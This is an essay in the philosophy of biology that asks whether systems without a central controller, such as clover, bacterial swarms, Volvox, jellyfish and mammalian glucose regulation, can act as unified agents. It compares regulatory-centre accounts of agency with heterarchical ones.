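# Can a system with independently regulated parts and no overall controller act as a unified agent?

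## What the question asks

White clover (*Trifolium repens*) is a low perennial herb of lawns and pastures. It spreads by stolons, stems that creep along the ground and root at intervals, so a single plant soon has many small units, each with its own leaf, bud and roots. It has no brain or other organ that directs the rest, and each growing tip responds to the light and soil around it. Yet clover and plants like it tend to end up with more of their leaves and roots where resources are more plentiful. Ecologists call this foraging and, according to *How Past and Present Influence the Foraging of Clonal Plants?*, have compared it with animal foraging since the 1980s. A rabbit clearly forages as a single animal. Clover may also forage as a whole plant, or it may be that only the tips forage and "the plant forages" is shorthand for many small events.

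The question arises for bee swarms, some organisations, and groups of computers that run one service together. In these systems, each part regulates itself by measuring some condition and changing what it does in response. No overall controller gathers information from the whole system and directs all the other parts. An agent, in the broadest sense, is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether a system without a controller can be one agent, and much of the disagreement arises because writers use "agent" and "no controller" to mean different things.

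The clover's local responses are fairly well known. *Phylogenetic Meta-Analysis of the Functional Traits of Clonal Plants* (2014) found that in stolon-forming plants, more light goes with shorter stretches of stem between leaves and more branching. A tip in good light therefore fills in the spot, while a tip in shade runs on. To study the response to soil, Pan, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of soil spatial configuration on Trifolium repens varies with resource amount*, planted 72 clover seedlings in pots divided into sixteen cells, some of rich potting soil and some of poor vermiculite. They varied the share of rich soil (a quarter or a half) and whether it lay in large blocks or small scattered patches. After eight weeks, in the pots with a quarter rich soil, the plants with scattered patches had spread their roots further and grown bigger than those with large blocks. In the pots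 with half rich soil, the layout made no significant difference. The length of the main stolons and the share of them that headed for rich patches did not vary with the layout in either case. Pan and colleagues suggest that roots respond mainly to soil and stolons mainly to light, which was uniform in their experiment. It is therefore slightly too simple to say that every tip does the same kind of thing.

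None of this establishes what is acting. *Ecological Consequences of Clonal Integration in Plants* (2016) describes foraging as benefiting the whole clone. Oborny (2019), in *The plant body as a network of semi-autonomous agents*, calls the parts agents and treats the plant as a connected group of them. These descriptions are compatible, since a whole can benefit from what its parts do without doing anything itself. For example, if everyone in a theatre leaves by the nearest door, the theatre empties quickly, but this doesn't show that the audience organised an evacuation.

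In *The Power of Movement in Plants* (1880), which he wrote with his son Francis and from which Oborny quotes, Charles Darwin observed that plants "do not of course possess nerves or a central nervous system". In the same passage he was struck by "the transmission of an influence from the excited part to another", after which the second part moves. He inferred that an animal's nerves serve only to make such transmission more perfect and the communication between parts more complete. If he was right, the parts of a clover and the parts of a rabbit differ only in how well they communicate. Darwin's remark does not settle whether the two organisms also differ only in degree as agents.

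### Five things "no overall controller" can mean

To say that a system has no overall controller is to say what it lacks. At least five quite different arrangements fit the description.

1. The parts follow the same rules and have no contact. Two pieces of one clover are in this position after a grazing animal has bitten through the stolon between them.
2. The parts exchange local signals. In some creeping plants a unit under attack by a herbivore sends a warning along the stolons to its neighbours.
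3. Several controllers influence one another and none is in charge of all the rest, which is called a heterarchy. A state with separate powers works this way, since parliament, government and courts each constrain the others.
4. A specialised subsystem does the coordinating, but it has no single location. The freshwater animal *Hydra* has a net of nerve cells throughout its body and no brain. (Some philosophers of biology call a subsystem that integrates all local regulation a regulatory centre, whether or not it sits in one place.)
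5. One part does lead, but the role passes from part to part. Cyclists in a breakaway take turns at the front, and whoever is there sets the pace.

These five systems differ greatly. The cyclists always have a leader, but not a permanent one. The severed clover pieces resemble each other but don't coordinate at all. *Hydra* has much of what people usually mean by a controller, except that it has no fixed location. An argument that shows one of these systems is or isn't an agent may therefore not apply to the other four, and a writer who uses "decentralised system" for plants, then committees, then server farms has probably changed the subject. A single system can also move from one arrangement to another. When a stolon dies, units that were exchanging signals now only share rules.

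That last change brings out the difference between sharing a rule and sharing information. Every part of a clover carries the same programme, meaning the same if-then rules: if the light is good, branch; if it is poor, lengthen the stem. Oborny describes such rules as functions from local conditions to a response, which natural selection can alter over generations. Call the rule f, and the conditions at two parts e₁ and e₂. If the parts share only the rule, their responses are f(e₁) and f(e₂). One may branch in the sun while the other lengthens its stem in the shade, and changing e₁ does not affect the second part's response. If the second part also receives information m from the first, its response is f(e₂, m), and a change at the first part can alter what the second does.

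Parts that follow the same rules can look coordinated even if they share no information. Two severed pieces of clover will both stretch at the same time during a cloudy week, just as two drivers who know the same highway code will both stop at red lights without knowing where the other is. Testing whether parts share information requires changing the conditions at one and watching the other.

### Three accounts of what an agent is

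On one account, an agent is a system that maintains itself by regulating its interaction with its environment. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets out three conditions for agency, which it presents as necessary and jointly sufficient. First, the system must distinguish itself from its environment, as a cell does by building its own membrane, rather than depend on an observer to draw the boundary. Second, it must be an active source of its interaction with the environment. Third, it must regulate this activity by a norm of its own, in the simplest case its own survival, so that it can fail. The paper expresses the second condition in equations. The state of the system, S, and the state of the environment, E, each change in a way that depends on both: dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E). The asymmetry between them comes from a further relation, Δp = H(S), which holds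 for some period and means that the system's state changes p, a parameter of the interaction. For example, a diver uses her muscles to push off a cliff, and although gravity then drives nearly all of her motion, she changed the conditions under which it acts on her. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. A Parkinson's tremor is not an action, because it follows no norm, and a kitten warmed by its mother is not the agent of the warming. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still treats agency as organised autonomy and applies the idea to systems ranging from protocells to humans.

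On the most familiar account in the philosophy of action, an agent wants something, represents how things stand, and acts because of the two together, as when someone opens the fridge because she wants milk and thinks there is some inside. Pettit (2023), a philosopher who works on group agency, takes it as common ground that an agent is a system that acts to bring about goals, fixed or flexible. It is harder to say when a system literally has goals. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* proposes a "unity condition" with two parts. Some set of the system's responses must fall under a single goal, meaning that each time the system did what it thought would achieve that goal, and the same set must not fall under any single mechanical rule. A float valve that shuts whenever the water rises fails the condition because one mechanical rule covers everything it does, and saying "it wants the tank full"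 adds nothing. An animal that reaches food by climbing on one day and digging on another has a better claim to having a goal, since climbing and digging may have nothing in common except the food.

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) starts with the person making predictions and distinguishes three strategies. One can predict a thing from its physics, from what it is designed to do (as people do with alarm clocks), or by treating it as a rational agent, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. To take that stance, one works out what the thing ought to believe, given its position and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. If this method predicts a system's behavior reliably and extensively, he argues, the system is a believer in the full sense. A lectern can be described as wanting to stay where it is, but it doesn't qualify, because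 the description predicts nothing that people didn't already know. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it then works is an objective fact, so he does not think that agency depends on the observer. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would still miss something real if they did not see that people were buying shares.

### What each account makes of the clover

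The clover has some of what the self-maintenance account requires. It rebuilds itself continuously, and water and nutrients pass between its units. But Barandiaran and colleagues also say that an agent acts as a whole, and that the isolated working of a local module does not count as the system's action. So if a tip lengthens because it is shaded, and nothing elsewhere in the plant affects this, the plant has not acted, even if the lengthening benefits it. A unit that has rooted and could survive alone seems able to meet all three conditions by itself. Whether the whole plant counts as an agent therefore depends on how much what passes along the stolons affects each tip's behavior, which researchers can measure.

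The goals-and-representations account is harder to apply, and the most suggestive evidence is ambiguous. Oborny describes experiments, not on clover, in which researchers reduced the light that a plant could use while raising the proportion of red to far-red light, which is normally a sign of a gap in the leaves above. The plants responded as if they had more light. A system that represents its surroundings can make this kind of mistake, but so can a simple mechanism that responds to the sign. A single tip probably fails the unity condition if one rule about light covers everything it does. The whole plant might do better, because branching in one place and spreading roots in another both bring in resources but have no obvious mechanical rule in common. A sceptic can reply that several useful rules are not yet a goal, and that it is hard to say where in a clover the thought that this is the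 way to get nitrogen would be. Some researchers whom Oborny reviews call plant behaviour non-cognitive for a related reason, that plants have no central processing or storage of information, while others define cognition broadly enough to include plants.

Dennett applies the intentional stance to plants, advising that where spring storms come late, people plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that it is spring. For clover, the question is whether to take the stance towards the unit or the whole plant, because the two can give different predictions. A unit that had to feed itself in poor soil should grow more root to make up for what it lacks. Pan and colleagues found that whole plants do this, growing more root relative to shoot in poorer pots. A unit that worked for a larger whole should take up whatever is plentiful where it stands and trade the surplus. Oborny cites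 experiments on white clover that found this pattern in connected units. This modestly favours treating the connected plant as the agent, since a design rule such as "when connected, specialise in what is abundant" would predict the same pattern.

These verdicts reflect a dispute about the role of observers. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, the observer, being an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. They also think behaviour alone is weaker grounds for attributing agency than knowledge of how the system is organised inside. Dennett can answer the regress by pointing out that his observer only finds the pattern rather than creating it. The point about organisation is harder for him to answer. He expects rich behaviour to severely limit how a system could be organised inside, but a clover's behaviour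 is not that rich. In such simple cases, the intentional stance can succeed with many kinds of internal organisation, including five rather different kinds of "no controller".

### Whether, and how many

Whether the whole is an agent is a separate question from how many agents there are. Philosophers call the second a question of individuation, which means deciding what counts as one thing of a kind. If the clover is an agent, its forty parts might not be agents, just as a rabbit's organs are not. Or the parts might be agents too, which makes forty-one. If the clover is not an agent, there may be forty agents or none. Dennett remarks, about rival interpretations of one person, that the presence of one real pattern does not rule out another. If the point also holds for patterns at different scales, nothing in his view prevents the plant and its parts from all being agents. Botanists count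 organisms in two ways, by genet, which is everything that grew from a single fertilised egg, and by ramet, which is a part that can live on its own. It would take an argument to turn either count into a count of agents.

Different kinds of evidence answer different parts of the question. Philosophical argument can show what an account of agency commits its holder to, for instance that anyone who requires the whole to act must care about what travels along the stolons, but it cannot discover what travels along them. Mathematics can prove that local rules of a certain kind are enough to produce some collective result, or that they never could be, but the proof applies to a real system only as far as its assumptions hold there. Experiments that cut a connection, or shade one part and watch another, can distinguish shared information from shared rules. They can establish that parts influence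 each other, but not how much influence makes an agent. Observation of organisations and software in operation shows how they behave under real loads and failures, but the observer can seldom change one thing and hold the rest still, so it is often unclear which of the five arrangements produced the behaviour.

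## The case that an agent needs a regulatory centre

When a bacterium swims towards food, it has no smaller agents inside it that could have done the swimming instead. Each cell in a many-celled body can take in nutrients, respond to its surroundings and keep itself alive, so when the body moves, perhaps only the cells acted. In *Multicellular agency*, Arnellos and Moreno (2015) compared a bacterial swarm, a green alga, the Venus flytrap and the jellyfish. They concluded that a many-celled body acts as a whole only if a specialised subsystem, which they call a regulatory centre, integrates the body's behaviour with its growth and metabolism. Of the four, they think only the jellyfish has one.

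The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The cells of a many-celled body are agents themselves.
2. So an action belongs to the whole body only if it issues from the whole, rather than from some part, and helps to maintain the whole, rather than one aspect of it. (This is an integrated action.)
3. A body that moves quickly and in many different ways can't coordinate its movements through local interactions between cells alone. It needs a subsystem that selects among the possible movements.
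4. For the movements to maintain the whole body, the same subsystem has to fit them to growth and metabolism.
5. So a many-celled agent needs a regulatory centre.

The self-maintenance account of agency makes it hard to deny that some cells are agents, since a swimming bacterium meets all of the account's conditions. A leaf cell is a less obvious case, because it doesn't move around and would soon die alone.

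The demand that an action come from the whole agent owes much to the philosopher Tyler Burge. In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) held that an action must be attributable to the whole organism and not merely to its subsystems. In his view, an organism can meet this condition without beliefs, desires or a brain. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, discusses Burge's example of the paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. When it eats, the whole cell turns so that its mouth faces the food, and Burge counts this as something the paramecium does. He attributes the widening of its gullet only to a subsystem, and he doesn't count the passage of proteins through its membrane as behaviour.

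Arnellos and Moreno add the requirement about maintenance. They point out that without it, any collaboration that benefited a group of agents would itself be an agent. Two neighbours who shared the cost of a fence would then form a third agent, which seems implausible.

### Behaviour that maintains the body that produces it

Arnellos and Moreno divide what an organism does into two kinds of process. Constitutive processes, namely development and metabolism, build and maintain the body. Interactive processes change the organism's surroundings to its benefit, in response to conditions it detects there. In an agent, each kind depends on the other, because the body produces and steers the behaviour and the behaviour maintains the body. They call this the constitutive-interactive closure principle, where "closure" means that the dependence runs in a loop. For example, a fox uses its nerves and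 muscles to catch a vole, and nutrients from the vole help maintain those nerves and muscles.

Put that way, the principle covers almost anything that has to find its food. For many-celled bodies, they also require that the behaviour help maintain the subsystem that steers it, and that this subsystem help control how the rest of the body develops and runs. Moving about to get food that all the cells share isn't enough.

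They support the stronger version by arguing that if an animal could not act, its nervous system would deteriorate, and eventually so would the whole animal, even if someone kept it fed. This seems too strong as a general rule. People with locked-in syndrome, who can usually move little more than their eyes, can live for years with their minds intact. But these people grew up moving, and the claim is more plausible for development, where an animal's own movements help determine how its body develops.

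### Four bodies that move

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that hunts other microbes in swarms of around 100,000 cells. Each cell pulls itself along with filaments that stick to nearby cells, and pushes itself from behind by secreting slime. The swarm travels one way for almost eight minutes and then reverses. When it reaches a colony of prey, waves of movement run through the swarm, sometimes for days, while the cells together break down and feed on the prey.

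The swarm's movement is the sum of its cells' local responses, though from a distance it looks like a pack hunting. The cells are all of the same type, with none specialised for sensing or for movement, and each responds to the chemistry immediately around it, which only the cells it touches can influence. Arnellos and Moreno also note that the swarm can't move and maintain a lasting body at the same time. When food runs out, the cells stop swarming and build a stationary mound in which some of them turn into spores.

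The green alga *Volvox carteri* has specialised cells. It is a hollow-looking sphere with almost 2,000 small swimming cells at its surface, each with an eyespot and two whip-like flagella, and 16 reproductive cells that don't swim. More than 99 per cent of its volume is a jelly that the cells secrete. It swims towards light at two or three metres an hour and holds its course well, even though, according to Arnellos and Moreno, biologists know of no direct communication between its cells.

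The structure of the *Volvox* sphere coordinates its cells. During development the flagella rotate until they all beat towards the rear. The rear is also heavier, and the cells at the front have the largest and most light-sensitive eyespots. Each cell then only has to respond to the light that reaches it for the sphere to travel in a sensible direction. This is the case of shared rules without shared information, except that the body also holds the cells in useful positions. But the arrangement is fixed for life, so an adult *Volvox* can swim towards light and do very little else. The beating flagella also stir nutrients in and waste out, so the alga can't easily put them to a new use.

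The swimming of *Volvox* fails both parts of the test for an integrated action. Each swimming cell starts its own movement, so the swimming doesn't come from the whole. It also does less to maintain the whole than one might expect, since a reproductive cell grows and divides well on its own if it has enough light.

A Venus flytrap closes its trap in about a tenth of a second. Inside the trap are a few sensitive hairs, and when an insect touches one, an electrical signal spreads across both lobes. One touch usually isn't enough. On the explanation that Arnellos and Moreno report, the first touch leaves a build-up of charged particles that lasts for a short while, and a second touch within about twenty seconds takes it past a threshold. Water then moves out of some of the cells, the pressure in them drops, and the trap shuts. (They add that researchers don't fully understand how the plant loads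 and releases this spring.)

Each trap on a flytrap can sense, retain a trace of what happened a few seconds ago, and move. It has no effect on the trap next to it, which may be open or digesting something else. Arnellos and Moreno conclude that closing is the action of a part. The reason is that nothing in the rest of the plant affects whether the trap closes. The fact that only a part moves can't be the reason by itself, since a person who waves moves only an arm. One could reasonably say that the trap is a better candidate for an agent than the whole flytrap, although the trap depends on the rest of the plant for its upkeep.

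They also give a deeper reason why the flytrap's repertoire stays small. Plants evolved to respond to changes in their surroundings by growing differently, which takes days or weeks. The trap is a fast mechanism that evolved within this slow body but is largely unconnected to it.

A jellyfish can swim slowly to feed, swim fast to escape, and catch prey with its tentacles. Some box jellyfish reach 1.8 metres a second, thousands of times the speed of *Volvox*. A jellyfish's body consists mostly of two sheets of tightly joined cells separated by a layer of jelly, and many of these cells can contract. The sheets can pass on an electrical signal by themselves, but only crudely. The signal spreads evenly in all directions, fades after a certain distance, and activates all the tissue it passes through.

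The nerve net removes these limits. It can carry a signal from any part of the animal to all the others, alter it on the way, and activate muscles that are far apart without activating those between them. This gives the jellyfish abilities that the sheets lack, as well as greater speed. Darwin thought that nerves serve only to make communication between the parts of a body more complete. If "more complete" includes reaching one part and not another, his description covers most of the difference between the jellyfish and the other three.

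The net also helps build the animal. Nerve cells release small proteins that influence how other cells divide and specialise, when eggs mature, and how a lost part regrows. The clearest example is the larva, which swims or creeps along the seabed until it reaches a suitable place to settle. Proteins released by a tuft of sensory cells at one end regulate this search. When the tuft meets the right chemical cue, it releases proteins that trigger the change into the next stage of life. The larva's nervous system therefore steers it to a place where it can grow up and develop a larger nervous system.

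Still, one case out of four is weak evidence for the conclusion. The jellyfish has nerves, but it also has muscle-like cells, sealed sheets of tissue and a partly enclosed gut, and the other three systems have none of these. The comparison therefore can't show that the nerves make the difference. Sponges are closer to a control, because they are animals without nerves. Some sponges contract their whole bodies, but slowly and stiffly, as a chemical signal passes from cell to cell. However, sponges also lack complete sheets of sealed tissue, so they differ from jellyfish in both respects. Arnellos and Moreno could accept this, because they hold that a body needs both the tissue and the nerves. But the argument for a regulatory centre then has to rest more on theory than on the comparison.

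### Why local interaction might not be enough

Much of the theory comes from the philosopher Wayne Christensen, whose *The evolutionary origins of volition* (2007) is about minds. Some cognitive scientists had proposed that the brain has no executive system and that what feels like deciding is the result of many simple systems competing and cooperating. Christensen replied that it isn't clear that such an arrangement would produce coherent behaviour when an animal has many complex systems that can interfere with one another and needs to focus on one thing. He argued that evolution therefore favours layers of control, with the highest layer performing the executive functions.

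Arnellos and Moreno take from him two limits on self-organisation, by which they mean global order that emerges from local interactions without anything selecting it. One limit is delay, because if each part influences only its neighbours, a change has to pass through every part in between. A change takes 99 steps to cross a row of 100 cells and 999 to cross a row of 1,000. A swarm creeping over soil can tolerate this delay, but a fish that has seen a pike needs to react faster.

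The other limit is imprecision. Suppose a body has ten muscles, each either tense or slack. It then has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible arrangements, and the animal needs certain ones for swimming and others for feeding. Local rules that reliably produce the same arrangement despite small disturbances will tend to produce only a few, while rules sensitive enough to reach hundreds will often produce the wrong one. So a self-organising system has to give up either reliability or variety, and the problem gets worse as the body becomes able to do more.

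Regulation, as Christensen defines it, avoids the trade-off. A specialised system senses the condition of the body and sends signals that select one state, or a small set of states, from all the body's possible states, so the local mechanisms no longer have to reach the right state by themselves. Deacon, a biological anthropologist, likewise writes that order emerging through self-organisation is not in itself regulation, because regulation requires changing the constraints on a process so that it moves towards or away from some target.

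This is a good argument, but its conclusion is weaker than the one Arnellos and Moreno need. In the passage they quote, Christensen calls regulation the "most effective means" of achieving global coherence in a system with complex functions. That is a claim about performance. It gives a reason to expect regulatory centres in animals that do many things quickly, but it also implies that a system with few functions can manage without one, which Arnellos and Moreno accept. If the *Myxococcus* swarm's only faults were slowness and imprecision, it would still be an agent, though a clumsy one with a small repertoire.

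Arnellos and Moreno exclude the swarm because they require an action to issue from the whole system, but they word this requirement in two ways. In their definition, they ask whether an action is attributable to the whole system. When they discuss the swarm, they deny that it acts because its movement has "no central issuance". These wordings are equivalent only if an action must issue from a centre to issue from the whole, which anyone who believes in decentralised agents denies. Bich and Bechtel, for example, hold that a network of controllers with none in charge can integrate an organism. The difference doesn't change the result for *Volvox*, because its cells don't influence one another at all and its swimming fails on either wording. It matters for any system in which information from every part can affect every other part but no part specialises in handling it.

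Arnellos and Moreno could reply that without a subsystem that specialises in integration, there is no way to tell an action of the whole from the interactions of many parts. They would be right that mutual influence is too weak a standard for agency. People in a crowd constantly influence each other's movements, and hardly anyone thinks that every crowd is an agent. Some further condition is therefore necessary, but a specialised subsystem is only one proposal for what it might be.

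### A centre without a location

A regulatory centre can be spread throughout the body. Arnellos and Moreno describe a jellyfish's nerve net as an essentially distributed network without centralised or hierarchical control, but also as the "self" of the animal and the source of its actions. These descriptions are consistent because Arnellos and Moreno define a centre by what it does. A subsystem is a regulatory centre if it brings all the body's local regulation under one overall standard.

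*Self-organization and Self-governance* describes an imaginary ship whose officers each lack any picture of the whole ship and only partly understand their instruments. Between them they take sightings, plot the ship's position on a map, compare it with the destination, choose a direction and pass orders to the crew, and then they start again. No single officer controls navigation. Yet they combine information from all over the ship to set one course, so one could sensibly say that the ship has a navigational centre in the functional sense, consisting of a procedure that several people carry out.

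(The jellyfish isn't the purest example of a spread-out centre, as it happens. Arnellos and Moreno mention that in some species nerve cells are at least six times denser in the head region than along the body, and that *Aglantha digitale* has rings of nerve tissue, which some biologists treat as a considerable degree of centralisation.)

If a centre is whatever integrates the whole, wherever it is, then the claim that an integrated agent needs a regulatory centre is true but almost trivial. Pollon raises a similar objection to Burge, who says that actions come from an organism's "central behavioral capacities". In larger animals, Burge roughly identifies these with whatever the central nervous system controls. But the nervous system also controls shivering, coughing and sneezing, which he doesn't regard as actions. In a single cell, the nucleus regulates nearly everything, including processes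 he wouldn't call behaviour, while the cell membrane has more direct control of swimming. Pollon finds no biological meaning of "central" that classifies the examples as Burge wants, and concludes that no evidence could count against Burge's account.

Arnellos and Moreno are in a better position, because they describe a regulatory centre without relying on its success at integrating. It consists of specialised cells, senses conditions in the body, and selects among the body's possible states. Most importantly, it is connected to the processes it controls but independent enough to vary without disrupting them. A thermostat is independent of a boiler in this way, because turning the dial doesn't interfere with the burning of the gas.

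Those who hold that an agent needs a regulatory centre think that only nerves can integrate the actions of a many-celled body. Hormones and other chemical signals act directly on metabolism and affect every cell that has the right receptor. Electrical signals can circulate within a network of nerve cells, form new patterns and reach particular targets, and apart from using energy they are largely independent of metabolism. Biologists can check each of these claims, which gives the thesis content but also makes it easier to refute, since one many-celled body that integrated its actions by chemical means would be enough.

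Closely related work sets a looser standard for a different question, which is what makes a group of cells an organism. Arnellos, Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo (2014), in *Organizational requirements for multicellular autonomy*, answered that the group must regulate its own development by collectively controlling how cells divide and specialise. In a talk on the same theme, *Autonomous Multicellular Organisms and Regulatory Developmental Mechanisms*, Arnellos described the control system as several mechanisms that operate between cells. Neither account requires nerves. So apparently a set of chemical mechanisms can be enough to unify a body's growth but not its actions, and the only grounds for treating the two differently are that action has to be fast and varied.

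Single cells create a further difficulty. Arnellos and Moreno count a bacterium as an agent, and Pollon's survey of single-celled organisms with nuclei suggests that control of their behaviour is spread over the nucleus, the membrane and the internal skeleton. If a paramecium can act as a unified agent without a centre, then agency as such doesn't require one. One reply is that the components of a paramecium aren't agents, so no centre is needed to settle who is acting. Another is that even some single cells have a small version of the separation between control and metabolism. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, a signalling system connects sensing to swimming, serves as a brief memory, and runs on a different timescale from the core metabolism. The first reply seems better to me, but it makes the whole case for a centre depend on the parts being agents themselves.

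### Fast movement and the exclusion of plants

Arnellos and Moreno begin by defining agency broadly, as any change an organism makes to its surroundings that benefits it. They say that an organism that can't move is an agent when it secretes a chemical to repel an attacker. Many plants do this. But all four of their cases are about movement, and they don't count the bending and directed growth of plants as relevant movement, citing Burge. By the end, they treat a condition on fast and versatile behaviour as a condition on multicellular agency in general.

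They do give reasons for concentrating on movement. An animal that moves changes which conditions it will meet next, so sensing and acting can guide each other from moment to moment, whereas a rooted plant has to deal with whatever arrives. Movement also makes coordination hardest, because a large body must act within fractions of a second while its chemistry works much more slowly. Growth, they argue, doesn't allow a clear line between constitutive and interactive processes. When a clover branches in a sunny spot, it builds its body and responds to its surroundings in a single process, so there aren't two separate processes that could form a loop.

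The last of these isn't quite right. A plant that releases a repellent when bitten affects its surroundings by a means other than growth, so plants have at least some interactive processes in the required sense. It is also unclear why growth that both maintains the body and deals with the world should count against a plant, since one could as easily describe it as the tightest possible connection between the two. Plants do lack a separate control system that can change the response without changing the body, but whether an agent needs one is the question under dispute.

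Some philosophers of biology suspect that the focus on movement is a prejudice. Linson and Calvo (2020), in *Zoocentrism in the weeds*, trace it to Aristotle, who treated the ability to move from place to place as a mark of cognitive agency and so left plants out. Segundo Ortin and Calvo, in *Are Plants Cognitive*, go further and argue that plant behaviour resembles animal behaviour closely enough for plants to literally be cognitive agents. The focus on movement may still be correct, and Arnellos and Moreno have reasons for it that Aristotle didn't. But saying that a clover isn't an agent because agents move quickly settles the question by definition, without examining the clover.

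The choice of the Venus flytrap has a similar effect. It is the plant that moves most like an animal, and its traps are unusually independent of one another. Slower plant processes involve more of the body. In their own summary of the botany, Arnellos and Moreno say that a branch's growth depends on more than the light it gets, because branches compete for water and nutrients from the roots. A branch in moderate shade may grow well if the other branches are in deep shade, but badly if they are in full sun. Its growth therefore depends on conditions elsewhere in the plant, while the closing of a trap does not. They would call this self-organisation, since the outcome emerges from competition and nothing selects it. They may be right, but the case is much less clear-cut than the flytrap.

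They soften this verdict considerably in their concluding remarks. They write that every living system maintains itself partly by intervening in its surroundings and is, in this sense, an agent. They grant that the swarm, the alga and the flytrap all qualify in this sense, which they call trivial, but object that people usually also take "agent" to mean that the action belongs to the whole. A clover is then an agent only in the trivial sense, and its cells are agents too, so the number of agents in a lawn depends heavily on which sense is used.

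Whether the clover can count as an agent in the full sense is partly an empirical question. Arnellos and Moreno relied on the botany of their time when they wrote that plants have no signals that can integrate what happens at separate sites. Experimenters have since tracked fast signals from one leaf to others. If such signals turned out to select among responses across the whole plant, the main remaining reason to exclude the clover would be that it is slow.

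## The case that distributed control is enough

Bich and Bechtel (2022), in *Organization needs organization*, argue that even an animal with a brain has no overall controller. They say its body contains many mechanisms that each control something and influence one another, but none is in charge of all the rest. Hardly anyone doubts that a rabbit is one agent, so if this is right, the lack of an overall controller can't be what stops a clover, which has no brain, from being one.

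Arnellos and Moreno could accept most of this, since their regulatory centre can be spread throughout the body. The disagreement is about whether some subsystem has to specialise in integrating the whole, or whether many controllers with narrower functions can integrate it together.

### Many controllers and no top

Bich and Bechtel begin by distinguishing production mechanisms from control mechanisms. Production mechanisms do the body's basic work, such as building proteins, releasing energy from food and moving limbs. A control mechanism measures a condition in or around the body and changes how another mechanism works in response. A thermostat controls a furnace in this way, though it produces no heat itself. The temperature alters one part of the thermostat, which moves another part that turns the furnace on or off.

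A mechanism can be controlled only if something about it is adjustable. Bich and Bechtel explain this in terms of constraints, where a structure C constrains a process P if C affects P but P leaves C unchanged for as long as P runs. A water pipe is a fixed constraint because it always directs the water the same way, while a tap is a flexible constraint because its setting can be changed. Control mechanisms work by adjusting flexible constraints in other mechanisms, and in a living thing they must also help maintain the organism that built them.

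A simple example is how *E. coli* regulates the enzymes it needs to live on lactose, the sugar in milk. Making them is wasteful if there is glucose to eat or no lactose around. One protein responds to the absence of glucose and another to the presence of lactose. Both act on the stretch of DNA that holds the genes for the enzymes, and the bacterium makes the enzymes only when both conditions hold. The two signals combine at the DNA they control, without anything comparing them beforehand.

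Bich and Bechtel (2022) add in *Control Mechanisms* that a controller must be partly independent of the basic metabolism. Arnellos and Moreno require a regulatory centre to have the same independence, but Bich and Bechtel find it in many small controllers.

They call the resulting arrangement a heterarchy and give it three features. Controllers may outnumber the things they control, as with the two proteins and the one set of genes. Even at what looks like the highest level, several controllers work fairly independently. And controllers often form loops, so that A controls part of B while B controls part of A. Loops make it impossible to rank the controllers, because if A is above B, B is above C and C is above A, then A is above itself.

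In a control pyramid, each level has fewer controllers than the one below, with a single controller at the top. Bich and Bechtel doubt that any organism has a mechanism that could fill that role. The top controller would have to determine every operation the body needs and make them all compatible, which is difficult even for a person at the top of an organisation.

Bechtel and Bich also think that evolution is unlikely to produce a hierarchy with one controller at the top, because it can't plan one. Controllers accumulate one at a time, and an easy way to get a new one is to connect an old sensor to something else. In *Grounding cognition* (2021), they compare this with a programmer's kludge, an inelegant fix that solves the immediate problem while disturbing as little else as possible. Nothing in this process arranges the controllers into a neat hierarchy. The basic production mechanisms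 are also very old, and altering them risks disrupting everything that depends on them, so adding another controller is safer.

Attempts to design simple artificial cells have gone much the same way. Tibor Gánti's chemoton, a theoretical minimal cell he proposed in 1975, had a metabolism, a membrane and a means of timing its own division. Later researchers pointed out that it would also have to control what crossed the membrane, or it could lose essential molecules along with its waste. Bich and Bechtel find this suggestive, though they admit there is little evidence of when or how *E. coli* acquired its controllers.

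These arguments work best against a strict hierarchy, in which the top controller determines everything. Few companies work that way, as Bechtel and Bich themselves note. A weaker top controller could leave most matters to local controllers and intervene only when two of them conflicted. It would need much less intelligence, and evolution could add it last, as one more kludge. General considerations about evolution therefore can't show that animals lack a controller of this kind.

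### Blood glucose in mammals

In *Autonomy and Heterarchy*, Bich and Bechtel (2026) use the control of blood glucose in mammals as their main example. Glucose is the body's main source of energy, and the brain depends on it heavily, so its level in the blood has to stay within limits whether the animal is eating or fasting.

After someone eats a bowl of rice, glucose passes from the gut into the blood, and the beta cells of the pancreas release more insulin. Insulin makes muscle and fat take up more glucose, and the liver store it as glycogen. It also makes the pancreas's alpha cells release less of another hormone, glucagon. Even without extra insulin, some of the glucose would leave the blood, because a high glucose level speeds up its own removal.

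A few hours later, blood glucose has fallen. The beta cells release less insulin, which lets the alpha cells release more glucagon. The liver then breaks down glycogen and makes new glucose from other materials. Insulin and glucagon are always in the blood, and only their amounts change. If blood glucose falls too far, the body also releases more adrenaline and cortisol, which help raise it. *Situating homeostasis in organisms* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) recounts how Walter Cannon, the physiologist who named homeostasis, described the release of adrenaline in a cold animal, where it starts heat production. A response to cold can therefore also affect blood glucose.

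None of these controllers can bring in more food, and the glycogen eventually runs out, so other controllers regulate eating. Ghrelin, a hormone that signals an empty gut, and leptin, a hormone that signals the presence of fat, both reach the arcuate nucleus, a cluster of neurons in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. These neurons help to start or restrain feeding. Their signals go to other neurons in the hypothalamus, which combine them with input from elsewhere and affect both appetite and wakefulness. Another cluster keeps a daily rhythm, so the body can prepare for a meal before it arrives.

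The pancreas isn't the overall controller, since it can't make anyone eat. Its alpha and beta cells also control each other. Insulin from the beta cells restrains the alpha cells, and glucagon from the alpha cells raises the glucose to which the beta cells respond. The arcuate nucleus affects feeding, but the beta cells can detect glucose without a signal from it. Surgeons have treated some people with type 1 diabetes by putting donated clusters of pancreatic cells into the liver, away from their usual nerve connections, and the cells still released insulin when glucose rose.

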